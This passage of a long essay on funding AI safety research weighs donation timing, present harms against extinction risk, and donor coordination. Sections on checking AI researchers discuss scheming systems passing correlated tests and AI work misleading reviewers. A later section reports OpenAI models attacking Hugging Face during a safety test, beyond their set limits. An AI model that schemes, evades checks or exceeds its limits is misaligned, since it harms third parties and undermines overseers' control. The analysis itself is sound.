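The patient funder's saving therefore crowds out some of the impatient funder's saving. Suppose the impatient funder has $90 million and the patient one has $10 million. On its own, the impatient funder would keep $18 million for later. Knowing that the patient funder will save $10 million, it keeps only $10 million and spends the other $8 million now. The patient funder's $10 million raises later spending by only $2 million.

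Over a longer period, waiting to spend can still be worthwhile. Impatient funders eventually use up their money, and each dollar from a patient funder then achieves much more. Trammell finds that the smaller a patient funder's share of the total funding, the more it typically gains by following its own spending schedule instead of an impatient one. In extreme cases, the best plan is to invest for centuries.

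That is poor advice for AI safety if the danger is near, because the model doesn't include a deadline. Someone who cares as much about people in the year 3000 as about people today is very patient in Trammell's sense. But if AI might end humanity within ten years, that person has an especially strong reason to spend the money before then.

### What became of earlier safety research

Learning from human feedback is probably the best example of safety research that proved useful later. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind reported that a simulated robot had learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments, each a choice between two short video clips. OpenAI applied the method to its commercial language models in early 2022 and to ChatGPT that November. When developers needed a way to make language models follow instructions, researchers had already been improving this one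 for nearly five years.

The example has limits as an argument for early funding by donors. AI companies did much of the work, and since the method makes products better, they might well have developed it a few years later without any concern about safety. The method also didn't solve the problem of getting good behaviour to carry over to new situations. Irving recalled that in about 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow model had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but when the team trained it to write poetry as well, it would write horribly racist poems.

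Some early theoretical work did worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, spent years studying the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would make decisions, and began a new set of research projects in 2017. In December 2020 it reported limited progress on those projects and said its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In 2024 it said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it prioritized policy and public communication.

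These examples fit Ord's point about nearsightedness. Researchers working on human feedback could test their ideas on the systems they had, while the theorists had to guess what advanced AI would be like, years before anyone had built a capable language model. But theory may take longer to become useful. In 2026 some researchers joined the nonprofit Resolution to continue work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decisions that the institute had helped to start. They describe their plans in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. It is too early to know whether the work will be useful.

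Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching roughly human level by 2040. Anyone who followed his advice would have spent a decade preparing and turned to specific research in about 2024. By 2026 the large funder Coefficient Giving thought transformative AI might arrive within the next few years (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). If that is right, the decade of preparation left very little time for the research, which is the danger Cotton-Barratt's argument was meant to guard against.

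### Saving money to buy AI research

If AI systems will soon do much of the research themselves, a donor might do better to save money and hire them instead of people. Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, discuss this in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. They think a donor who invests with this in mind could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. The money would then buy AI researchers who can replace human ones, so organisations could grow without the slow process of finding and training staff. They make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the explosion, on subjects such as interpretability and defence against biological attacks. MacAskill discussed buying AI labour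 again in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

In the earlier example, a tenfold return would turn the invested dollar into $10 of research, compared with $2.86 from training. Investing would fund more research on average even with a 70% chance of losing everything.

However, other donors' investments will probably grow too. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, points out that most future donors who take AI seriously already own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor could provide half of all the funding this year by giving $1 billion. If the donor waits for that money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others plan to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of the total. If the good a donor does is proportional to their share of the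 funding, giving now does about 50 times as much good.

This is a strong objection if returns to funding diminish as quickly as Carol N assumes. But if AI researchers are as good as human ones and anyone can buy more of them, the second hundred billion dollars could be nearly as useful as the first. Forethought's case depends much more on how quickly returns to funding diminish than on the exact investment return.

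AI shares could also fall before donors sell them. At a July 2026 event described in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, said that forecasts of future giving depend on the valuations of two potentially volatile companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. How much a fall would matter depends on its cause. If progress in AI had stalled, people would have more time to do the research themselves. If AI kept improving but competition wiped out the companies' profits, donors would lose their money just when they had planned to use it.

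The money might also arrive too late to matter. A commenter on Carol N's post quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that by then humanity will either have lost or be doing well and have plenty of funding. Carol N replies that MacAskill sees a wide range of possible futures even if humanity survives, some far better than others. Someone who agrees with MacAskill has more reason to save, because money could still influence a lot after the immediate danger had passed. But this is a reason to save for other purposes, and it gives little support to delaying safety research.

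There is more agreement about organisations. Coefficient Giving says that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need calendar time to hire and plan. MacAskill worries that his argument will fail if donors have to learn to give well through real-world experience, one step at a time. He also thinks that the best use of money now will often be preparing donors to give more effectively later. The two sides still disagree widely on amounts. Carol N reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and favours 30–50% instead. Forethought considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

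### Checking the work of AI researchers

Resolution, which Irving helped to found in 2026, is already trying to automate safety research. Its launch announcement says that coding agents have been good enough to run experiments since late 2025 and that AI has recently made real progress in mathematics. Resolution plans to use both experiments and mathematics, because a result that holds up under both is less likely to be false progress. A $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving will pay for researchers and a large amount of computing.

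It also gives a reason why savings alone may not be enough. AI companies may keep their best models to themselves for long periods and refuse to share them with outside groups that lack good security. A donor who has saved a lot of money might then find that the most useful AI labour isn't for sale, or is available only to organisations that prepared for it years earlier.

Resolution is not confident that automation will work in time, partly because AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, explain this problem in detail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They worry that AI systems doing alignment research could, even without trying to deceive anyone, convince people that the next AI system is safe when it isn't.

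One reason is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but releasing a dangerous AI system to find out whether the research was right could be catastrophic.

People can also make mistakes when they combine good studies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal. A safe system passes every test, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, so that a scheming system passes either all of them or none, they provide only as much evidence as one test, and the chance falls only to 33%. Bowkis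 and colleagues expect such hidden connections to be more common when copies of one AI system do all the research.

Automated research already works on some better-defined problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known faults in AI systems, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. According to the paper, the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The experiments also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

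Long-term safety research includes much of that open-ended work, so donors who plan to buy AI labour first need reliable ways to judge what it produces. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several projects that could start now. Researchers could ask an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers and see whether reviewers with AI assistance find them. They could also give AI systems the notes and code from a finished project whose results the systems haven't seen, and check whether they reach the right conclusions. If reviewers miss the hidden errors, researchers will have to improve the method and test it again, which will take years that donors can't make up for by saving more money.

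## The claim that present harms should come first

Many researchers in AI ethics, which studies how AI systems already in use affect people, think money and political attention should go first to helping the people AI is harming today, ahead of long-term safety research.

The dispute became prominent in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to their 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that identify AI-made media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way. They listed the exploitation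 of workers and theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial also argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for better AI and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the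 debate about regulation.

People who argue that present harms should come first usually give several reasons. They say that present harms are certain, and that the victims are identifiable and tend to have little power. They also say that talk of distant danger suits AI companies, and that attention and money are limited. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

### Certain harms and named victims

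In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. These harms can be observed without forecasting. An essay in Noema argues that uncertainty grows so quickly over longer periods that planning around distant forecasts becomes impractical. The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

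Price and Connelly reply that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly say that the editors of *Nature* could not have known enough to rule out a threat to humanity from AI, though they do not claim to know that there is one.

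This is a good answer to people who want to ignore long-term risk, but a weaker one to people who would study it after dealing with present harms, because it doesn't show how to divide a budget. Knowing that a harm is real also doesn't mean knowing that a remedy will work. We know that police arrest innocent people because of faulty software, but a particular research grant may not prevent any of those arrests.

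Part of the 2023 case has also become less convincing. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls that cannot reason, but AI systems have since made real progress in mathematics and taken over much of the work of programming. This progress weakens their description of powerful AI as a fantasy, which depends on that comparison, but it doesn't affect their list of harms.

Gebru and colleagues make the argument from named victims, which is that people affected by AI now should have a say in decisions about it. They mention migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will pay much more to save an identified person than to prevent a death among strangers. Supporters of long-term research can fairly say that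 victims matter just as much when nobody can yet identify them.

Named victims can explain what went wrong and say whether a remedy has helped. Researchers working on future systems often lack that kind of feedback.

### Who has the least power

Many present harms fall on people who were already badly off. Hanna and Bender write that gig workers and contractors label toxic material so that chatbots will avoid it, and that this work is repetitive, often traumatic and poorly paid. Someone who believes society should help the worst off first has a reason to start with these harms, even if the risk of a later catastrophe is real.

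Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres take this further. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they believe motivate the attempt to build artificial general intelligence. A profile of Gebru in TIME reports their view that these ideologies lead people to tolerate poverty and severe inequality for a slightly higher chance of a good outcome for humanity. Their objection is similar to the one against multiplying tiny probabilities by vast numbers of future lives. But the case for reducing existential risk doesn't have to rest on those numbers, because extinction would also kill everyone alive today, including the poor.

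Supporters of long-term work reply that future people have even less power than people harmed today. Someone defamed by a chatbot can sue the company, complain to a newspaper and vote for stricter laws, while someone born in 2150 cannot yet do any of these things. Supporters argue that companies and politicians therefore already have some reason to deal with present harms, and that an extra dollar should do more good on problems that nobody else is funding.

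Critics answer that many of today's victims can't use these rights in practice. A migrant can't vote in the country that uses software to turn them away. A contractor who reads violent text all day may live in a different country from the company that profits. A job applicant may never learn that a program rejected them, and so never think to sue. The Hollywood actors and writers who went on strike in 2023 had unions to bargain over AI, but most gig workers don't. Some present harms are much more neglected than others, so it makes more sense to compare particular problems than to assume that all present harms are well funded.

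Some of the work on present harms is also a public good. Suppose a company's hiring program screens 50,000 applicants a year, and an independent audit would cost $200,000. If the audit is worth $20 to the average applicant, it is worth $1 million in total, but no single applicant has a reason to pay for it. Published results would also help people who apply to other companies that use the same program. A group lawsuit can solve part of this problem, but only if someone already suspects the program is unfair.

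Accident reporting is also prone to free riding, because a company that reports its own failure embarrasses itself while everyone else can learn from the report. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes copying aviation, where a confidential database collects reports of near misses. Free riding is therefore a reason to subsidise this work too, and gives long-term research no special claim to subsidy.

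### Whether talk of extinction helps AI companies

Hanna and Bender call warnings of extinction a "maneuver" by AI companies. Executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made voluntary commitments about the most serious risks, but Hanna and Bender considered these commitments toothless. In the summary of their paper on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres argue that companies use the language of safety to evade accountability. Gebru and colleagues add that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the people who build a system to the system itself. Bender made the charge again in 2026, saying in a BBC interview that companies' warnings distract people from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

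Swoboda and colleagues examine the charge. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, as they do in many industries, but tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down the dangers of their products. Frightening the public would also be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation. Many signatories of the May 2023 statement were academics with no AI product to sell.

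One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper does not come from neutral observers. Its explanations are still plausible, though they don't rule out that companies benefit. A large developer might welcome rules on extreme risks if it could afford to comply and its smaller competitors couldn't. A warning may also help the company that makes it if only a voluntary promise follows, because the company can then spend little, as OpenAI's unkept pledge of computing power showed. A binding limit on training could cost the company a great deal.

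*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) doubts that the executives meant what they signed. It argues that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. This argument underestimates the free-rider problem. An executive can sincerely fear a race and still take part in it, because shutting down one company would not stop its rivals. Still, the inconsistency shows that outsiders should judge companies by what they spend and what rules they accept.

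The warnings could be true even if they help companies, and whatever the history of the ideas behind them. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build general AI back to the eugenics movement. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay in Asterisk, the writer Ozy Brennan questions whether their TESCREAL label explains anything. The ambition could produce dangerous machines whether or not it came from eugenics.

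Gebru and Torres make a stronger point about engineering. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their argument that nobody can properly test the safety of a system without defined uses, so developers should build systems with a clear and limited purpose. Engineers can check whether a program that reads X-rays works, but they can't list everything a general-purpose agent might do. If every developer followed this advice, the world would need much less research on controlling superhuman AI. But the advice requires restraint, so developers have an incentive to free ride, just as they do with a pause.

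### Limited attention and money

The two causes compete most directly in the argument about limited resources. If a government has only one team working on AI, time the team spends on extinction can't go to discrimination. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes the moderate position that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but should also understand the existential threat, because protective measures will become necessary as AI approaches human ability.

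Price and Connelly find it absurd to suggest that people can't worry about two things at once. People can worry about both present harms and extinction, but money spent on one can't also be spent on the other. Swoboda and colleagues look at what politicians have done. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. These examples suggest that concern about extinction didn't push present harms off the agenda, although they can't show what politicians would have done without that concern.

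The two sides can also describe the same budget in opposite ways. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on AI risks, with $80 million for present harms and $20 million for long-term ones. Warnings about extinction then attract new donors, and the total rises to $150 million, with $60 million for long-term risks. Work on present harms has gained $10 million, but its share has fallen from 80% to 60%. If the warnings had only shifted existing grants to long-term risks, funding for present harms would have fallen. Whether long-term work takes money from work on present harms therefore depends on how much of the long-term funding is new.

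### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

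The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human survival. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

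Reading headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

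| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only the −0.42 effect supports the idea of distraction. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, people in every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

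This is good evidence that concern about one danger does not automatically reduce concern about another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary, goes further and concludes that the claim of distraction is untrue. The experiments can't show that, because they measured people's reactions to a few headlines, while critics are worried about years of news coverage and lobbying. Participants could also give every danger a high rating, but a foundation that gives $10 million to one project can't give the same money to another. The people who decide how to spend the money are mostly officials and wealthy donors, who may react differently from members of the public who take online surveys. To find out how budgets change, researchers would have to track grants, staff and legislation over time.

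Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns about extinction had not mobilised people for long, and that people became more concerned about AI when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Supporters of long-term research who want a mass movement may therefore need to campaign on present harms, whichever problems they think should come first.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" leave out

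People often describe the dispute as one between near-term and long-term risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these labels mix up four different questions:

- **Capabilities:** is the concern about today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** are the effects immediate or far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
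- **Extremity:** does the work cover harms of every size, or concentrate on the largest?

All four are matters of degree, and the answers don't always go together. Software already in use could change for generations what people expect to keep private. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years may support "long-term" research mainly to protect people alive now.

Confusing these questions has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was not an existential threat because few of the experts he surveyed expected it soon. But Nick Bostrom's case for taking the threat seriously did not assume that superhuman AI was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. That disagreement is easier to make progress on, because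 people can examine what earlier research achieved.

Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the main conflict is between working on harms that are certain and harms that would be extreme. They also warn that arguments between two camps lead researchers to neglect issues in between, such as how AI will affect particular industries over the next five to ten years. Their questions help people see why they disagree, but don't settle how to divide a budget. Two people may agree on all the facts and still fund different work if one wants to help the worst off first and the other wants to save the most lives.

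### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two camps cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Countries with very different beliefs reached such an agreement when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas recommend this approach when a practical problem is urgent and nobody expects to resolve the underlying disagreement soon.

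They see four areas where this could work:

- **Publication:** norms that make researchers think about misuse before they release their work. One camp worries about fraud and disinformation today, and the other about the open release of much more powerful systems later.
- **Weapons:** international rules for military AI, on which activists from both camps have already worked together.
- **Public debate:** policies against AI-generated disinformation.
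- **Personal autonomy:** limits on hidden systems that monitor people and shape their behaviour. These systems exploit people now, and a future government could use stronger ones to make its own values permanent.

Stix and Maas also give three historical examples. In 1975 biologists and lawyers agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering at a conference in Asilomar, California. Technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled bitterly in public in 2003 and may have lost influence as a result. Three cases chosen to illustrate an argument are weak evidence that unity gives experts more influence, but the first two do show that experts can cooperate without agreeing on everything.

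Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements have drawbacks. An agreement may collapse when AI changes and the partners discover they wanted different things. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without committing anyone to anything. A certification scheme with named tests is much more useful.

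The approach probably works better for laws than for grants. Both camps can support the same law without giving up much, and a law against AI-generated disinformation applies regardless of why each camp supported it. But the camps still compete for money when they apply to the same foundation.

### Research that serves both aims

Two AI researchers, Brauner and Chan, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, that work on current problems could help to prevent extinction. For example, interpretability research might help a rejected applicant find out why a model turned down their loan, and help a developer find out whether a model is hiding its goals. Independent auditors need access to a company's models whether they are testing for racial bias or for the ability to design a virus. Kasirzadeh recommends public funding for open tools that monitor AI systems after their release,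 which would help regulators and small developers with both kinds of danger.

Much of the safety literature was already practical. Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that very few were explicitly about extinction. About two-thirds proposed or tested a specific way to reduce a risk, often in engineering or cybersecurity. The review left out the blog posts and preprints in which researchers concerned about extinction often publish, so it probably understates their share of the field.

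Some people conclude that separate research on superhuman AI is unnecessary, because AI is dangerous due to human carelessness, overconfidence and malice, which society already has good reasons to control. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. For example, testing products on ordinary users won't reveal a system that behaves well only until it has more power.

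Other projects serve only one aim. Paying artists for the use of their work, or recovering delivery drivers' stolen wages, does nothing to keep a superhuman system under control. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which may reduce discrimination without making a catastrophe less likely. Research on how two superhuman systems should debate each other does very little for someone the police have wrongly arrested. A funder has to choose between these projects even if the two camps get along well.

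### Separate fields and separate funds

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the fields, so cooperation depends on a few people. But the fields are less divided than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by keywords, and about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

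In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to judge how each of 3,555 papers treated the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, and 59 tried to connect the two fields while taking their disagreements seriously. Most of the disengagement is probably harmless, since a paper about bias in loan decisions has no particular need to discuss extinction. But they also found that both fields worry about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance, so some researchers may be duplicating each other's work.

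This separation adds another free-rider problem. If an audit tool would help both camps, each camp's funders can wait for the other's to pay. They may prefer to wait, because they can spend the money they save on projects that only their own camp values. The most broadly useful work could then get less money than work that appeals to only one camp.

Funders' stated purposes differ widely. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten US foundations that includes the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, launched in October 2025 with a plan to spend $500 million over five years. Its purpose is mainly to give ordinary people more influence over AI, and its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder concerned with existential risk, has long chosen its priorities mainly by how large the effects would be. In a 2016 statement that Prunkl and Whittlestone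 quote, the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, said it was more interested in developments that "would affect more people and more deeply".

The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund has a different purpose from either. It supports nonprofits working in community services, the arts and local journalism, and helps them explore how they could use AI. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, October 2026) announced $50 million in grants to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, DC, after a first $50 million round the year before. One grantee in North Carolina used AI for office work and helped its partner schools double the public health funding they receive for students. Grantees can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products.

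The fund focuses on people alive today, but most of the projects it describes use AI to provide a service, and reducing harm from AI is not one of its three priorities. Its stated aims do not include auditing hiring software or supporting traumatised data workers, for example. Not all present-focused spending therefore goes towards present harms, just as not everything that developers call safety is long-term research.

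### What AI agents changed in 2026

The incidents of July 2026 fit both descriptions of AI risk, present harm and long-term risk. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a safety test and did real damage. The attack was also an early case of an AI system acting outside the limits its developers thought they had set, which researchers concerned about long-term risk had predicted for years.

In terms of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four questions, loss of control has become more certain and more immediate, and it no longer depends on future systems. This weakens the comparison with overpopulation on Mars. The two camps also have more to agree on. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to be accountable for what their products do, and that rule clearly applies to a company whose agent breaks into someone else's computers. A public record of such incidents would help future victims and give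 researchers evidence about how control fails.

The incidents do less to settle which harms should come first. A break-in at a technology company is far less serious than human extinction, and people can reasonably disagree about how much evidence it provides about that risk. Critics can also object to descriptions of a model that "escaped", because people at OpenAI designed the test and were responsible for containing it. The victim, Hugging Face, has engineers to investigate an attack and lawyers to seek compensation, while a migrant whom a border system wrongly rejects is no better off because developers now monitor their agents more closely.

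## Who pays for safety research and how donors wait for one another

Outside the AI companies, a few wealthy donors pay for most long-term AI safety research. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated that the world spent only about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. By 2023 three funds alone were giving about $80 million a year, and in 2026 one new organisation received a grant of up to $160 million.

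### What the totals count

The estimates for the years in between aren't directly comparable. 80,000 Hours estimated about $40 million for 2019, but it counted only donors in the effective altruism movement and relied on the grant records of one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Ord's range for 2020, $10 million to $50 million, covers all efforts to reduce the risk from AI. A fuller breakdown exists for 2023, but it combines grant databases with a good deal of guesswork.

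| Source of money in 2023 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about 30 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about 4 |
| Safety teams at four AI companies | about 32 |
| Academic research, mostly with government money | about 11 |

The company figure comes from guessing how many people worked on safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller start-up, Conjecture, and multiplying that number by twice their salary to cover other costs. It probably understates what the companies spent on computing. The rows add up to about $123 million, but some of that money is counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly makes small grants to individuals, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Open Philanthropy also put $5 million into a two-year programme at the US National Science Foundation that accounts for most of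 the last row.

Annual funding totals also depend heavily on whether they count money when a charity receives it or when the charity spends it. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave a research centre in Berkeley $11 million to spend over five years, and a chart of grants by year shows all of it in 2021. The same year, the Future of Life Institute received $665 million in cryptocurrency, many times what the whole field was spending.

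Giving has grown a lot since 2023, but the largest funder's headline figures cover every cause it supports. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. Much of this has nothing to do with AI. In 2026, Coefficient Giving announced the largest grant in its history, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with $64 million of it from the charity evaluator GiveWell. In earlier records, AI safety accounts for about $336 million, or 12%, of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given. The same share of the 2025 total would be about $120 million, but the share may have changed.

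The size of the grant to Resolution, a nonprofit trying to automate safety research, is easier to establish. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a firm base and that the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The base alone is about as large as the estimate for worldwide spending in 2024, though Resolution will presumably take more than a year to spend it. Resolution plans to pass some of the base on to other researchers, so anyone adding up the field's funding could also count that part twice by mistake.

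Governments and companies also put money into shared funds. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million from governments, companies and charities, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the fund's first grants.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer very critical of the AI safety movement, has mapped the organisations and donors concerned with existential risk from AI and arrives at a much larger total, $2.879 billion. This includes both money already given and money donors are only expected to give, so it isn't comparable with the yearly figures. The map is better evidence of how many organisations depend on the same donors than of how much research anyone has paid for.

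Outside funding for AI safety has grown from about $9 million a year to somewhere in the hundreds of millions, but no one can give a more precise figure. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says the exact amount of philanthropic money is hard to know. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, collects public information but can't include gifts that donors keep private.

### Why donors want to give last

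Investors compete to be first to back a promising company because early backers get more shares for each dollar. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform launched in 2026, points out that donors to charity all want to be last instead, because if others have already paid for a project, a donor has more money left for causes that only they care about.

Suppose two donors have $10 million each, and both want a $6 million project that tests AI systems for deception. Each also has a favourite project that the other doesn't care about and that could use any amount of money. Each values the shared project as much as $9 million spent on their own favourite. The table shows how well each donor does, measured in millions of dollars' worth of spending on their favourite.

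| Who pays for the shared project | First donor | Second donor |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays $3 million | 7 + 9 = 16 | 7 + 9 = 16 |
| The first donor pays $6 million | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
| Nobody | 10 | 10 |

Either donor would rather pay the whole bill than lose the project, since 13 is better than 10. But each does best if the other pays, and knows the other would pay if it had to. So each has a reason to wait for the other to pay.

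If the two donors must decide at the same moment without talking, and split the bill if both offer, the only outcome that treats them alike is for each to offer half the time. Offering and waiting are then each worth 14.5 on average. A quarter of the time neither offers, and a project both wanted goes unfunded.

Real donors can talk to each other, and they can change their minds later. But waiting can do harm even when somebody eventually pays. Lightcone Commons says that charities typically wait more than six months for an answer to a grant application, and that people often have to apply to dozens of funders separately. Not all of that delay comes from donors watching one another. In the meantime, a researcher with rent to pay may take a job at an AI company. Lightcone Commons also says that, over time, donors who feel they are paying far more than their share become discouraged and give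 less.

### When one funder is much larger than the rest

In 2023 Open Philanthropy made more than half of the grants given by the three funds in the table. A small donor considering the same projects has to guess what Open Philanthropy will do.

One donor's gift can crowd out another's. Suppose a large funder thinks an interpretability team should have $5 million and will top the team up to that amount. If a small donor gives the team $200,000, the large funder gives $4.8 million and spends the other $200,000 on the next project on its list. The team is no better off, and the small donor has in effect funded that next project, probably without knowing what it is.

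A small donor can sometimes do more good by not funding the best project. Suppose the donor thinks a dollar does 3 units of good at the interpretability team, 2 units at a small workshop the large funder has never heard of, and 1 unit at the large funder's next project. If the large funder is sure to top up the team, a dollar the donor gives the team only frees a dollar for that next project, where it does 1 unit of good. The donor should therefore support the workshop, where the dollar does 2.

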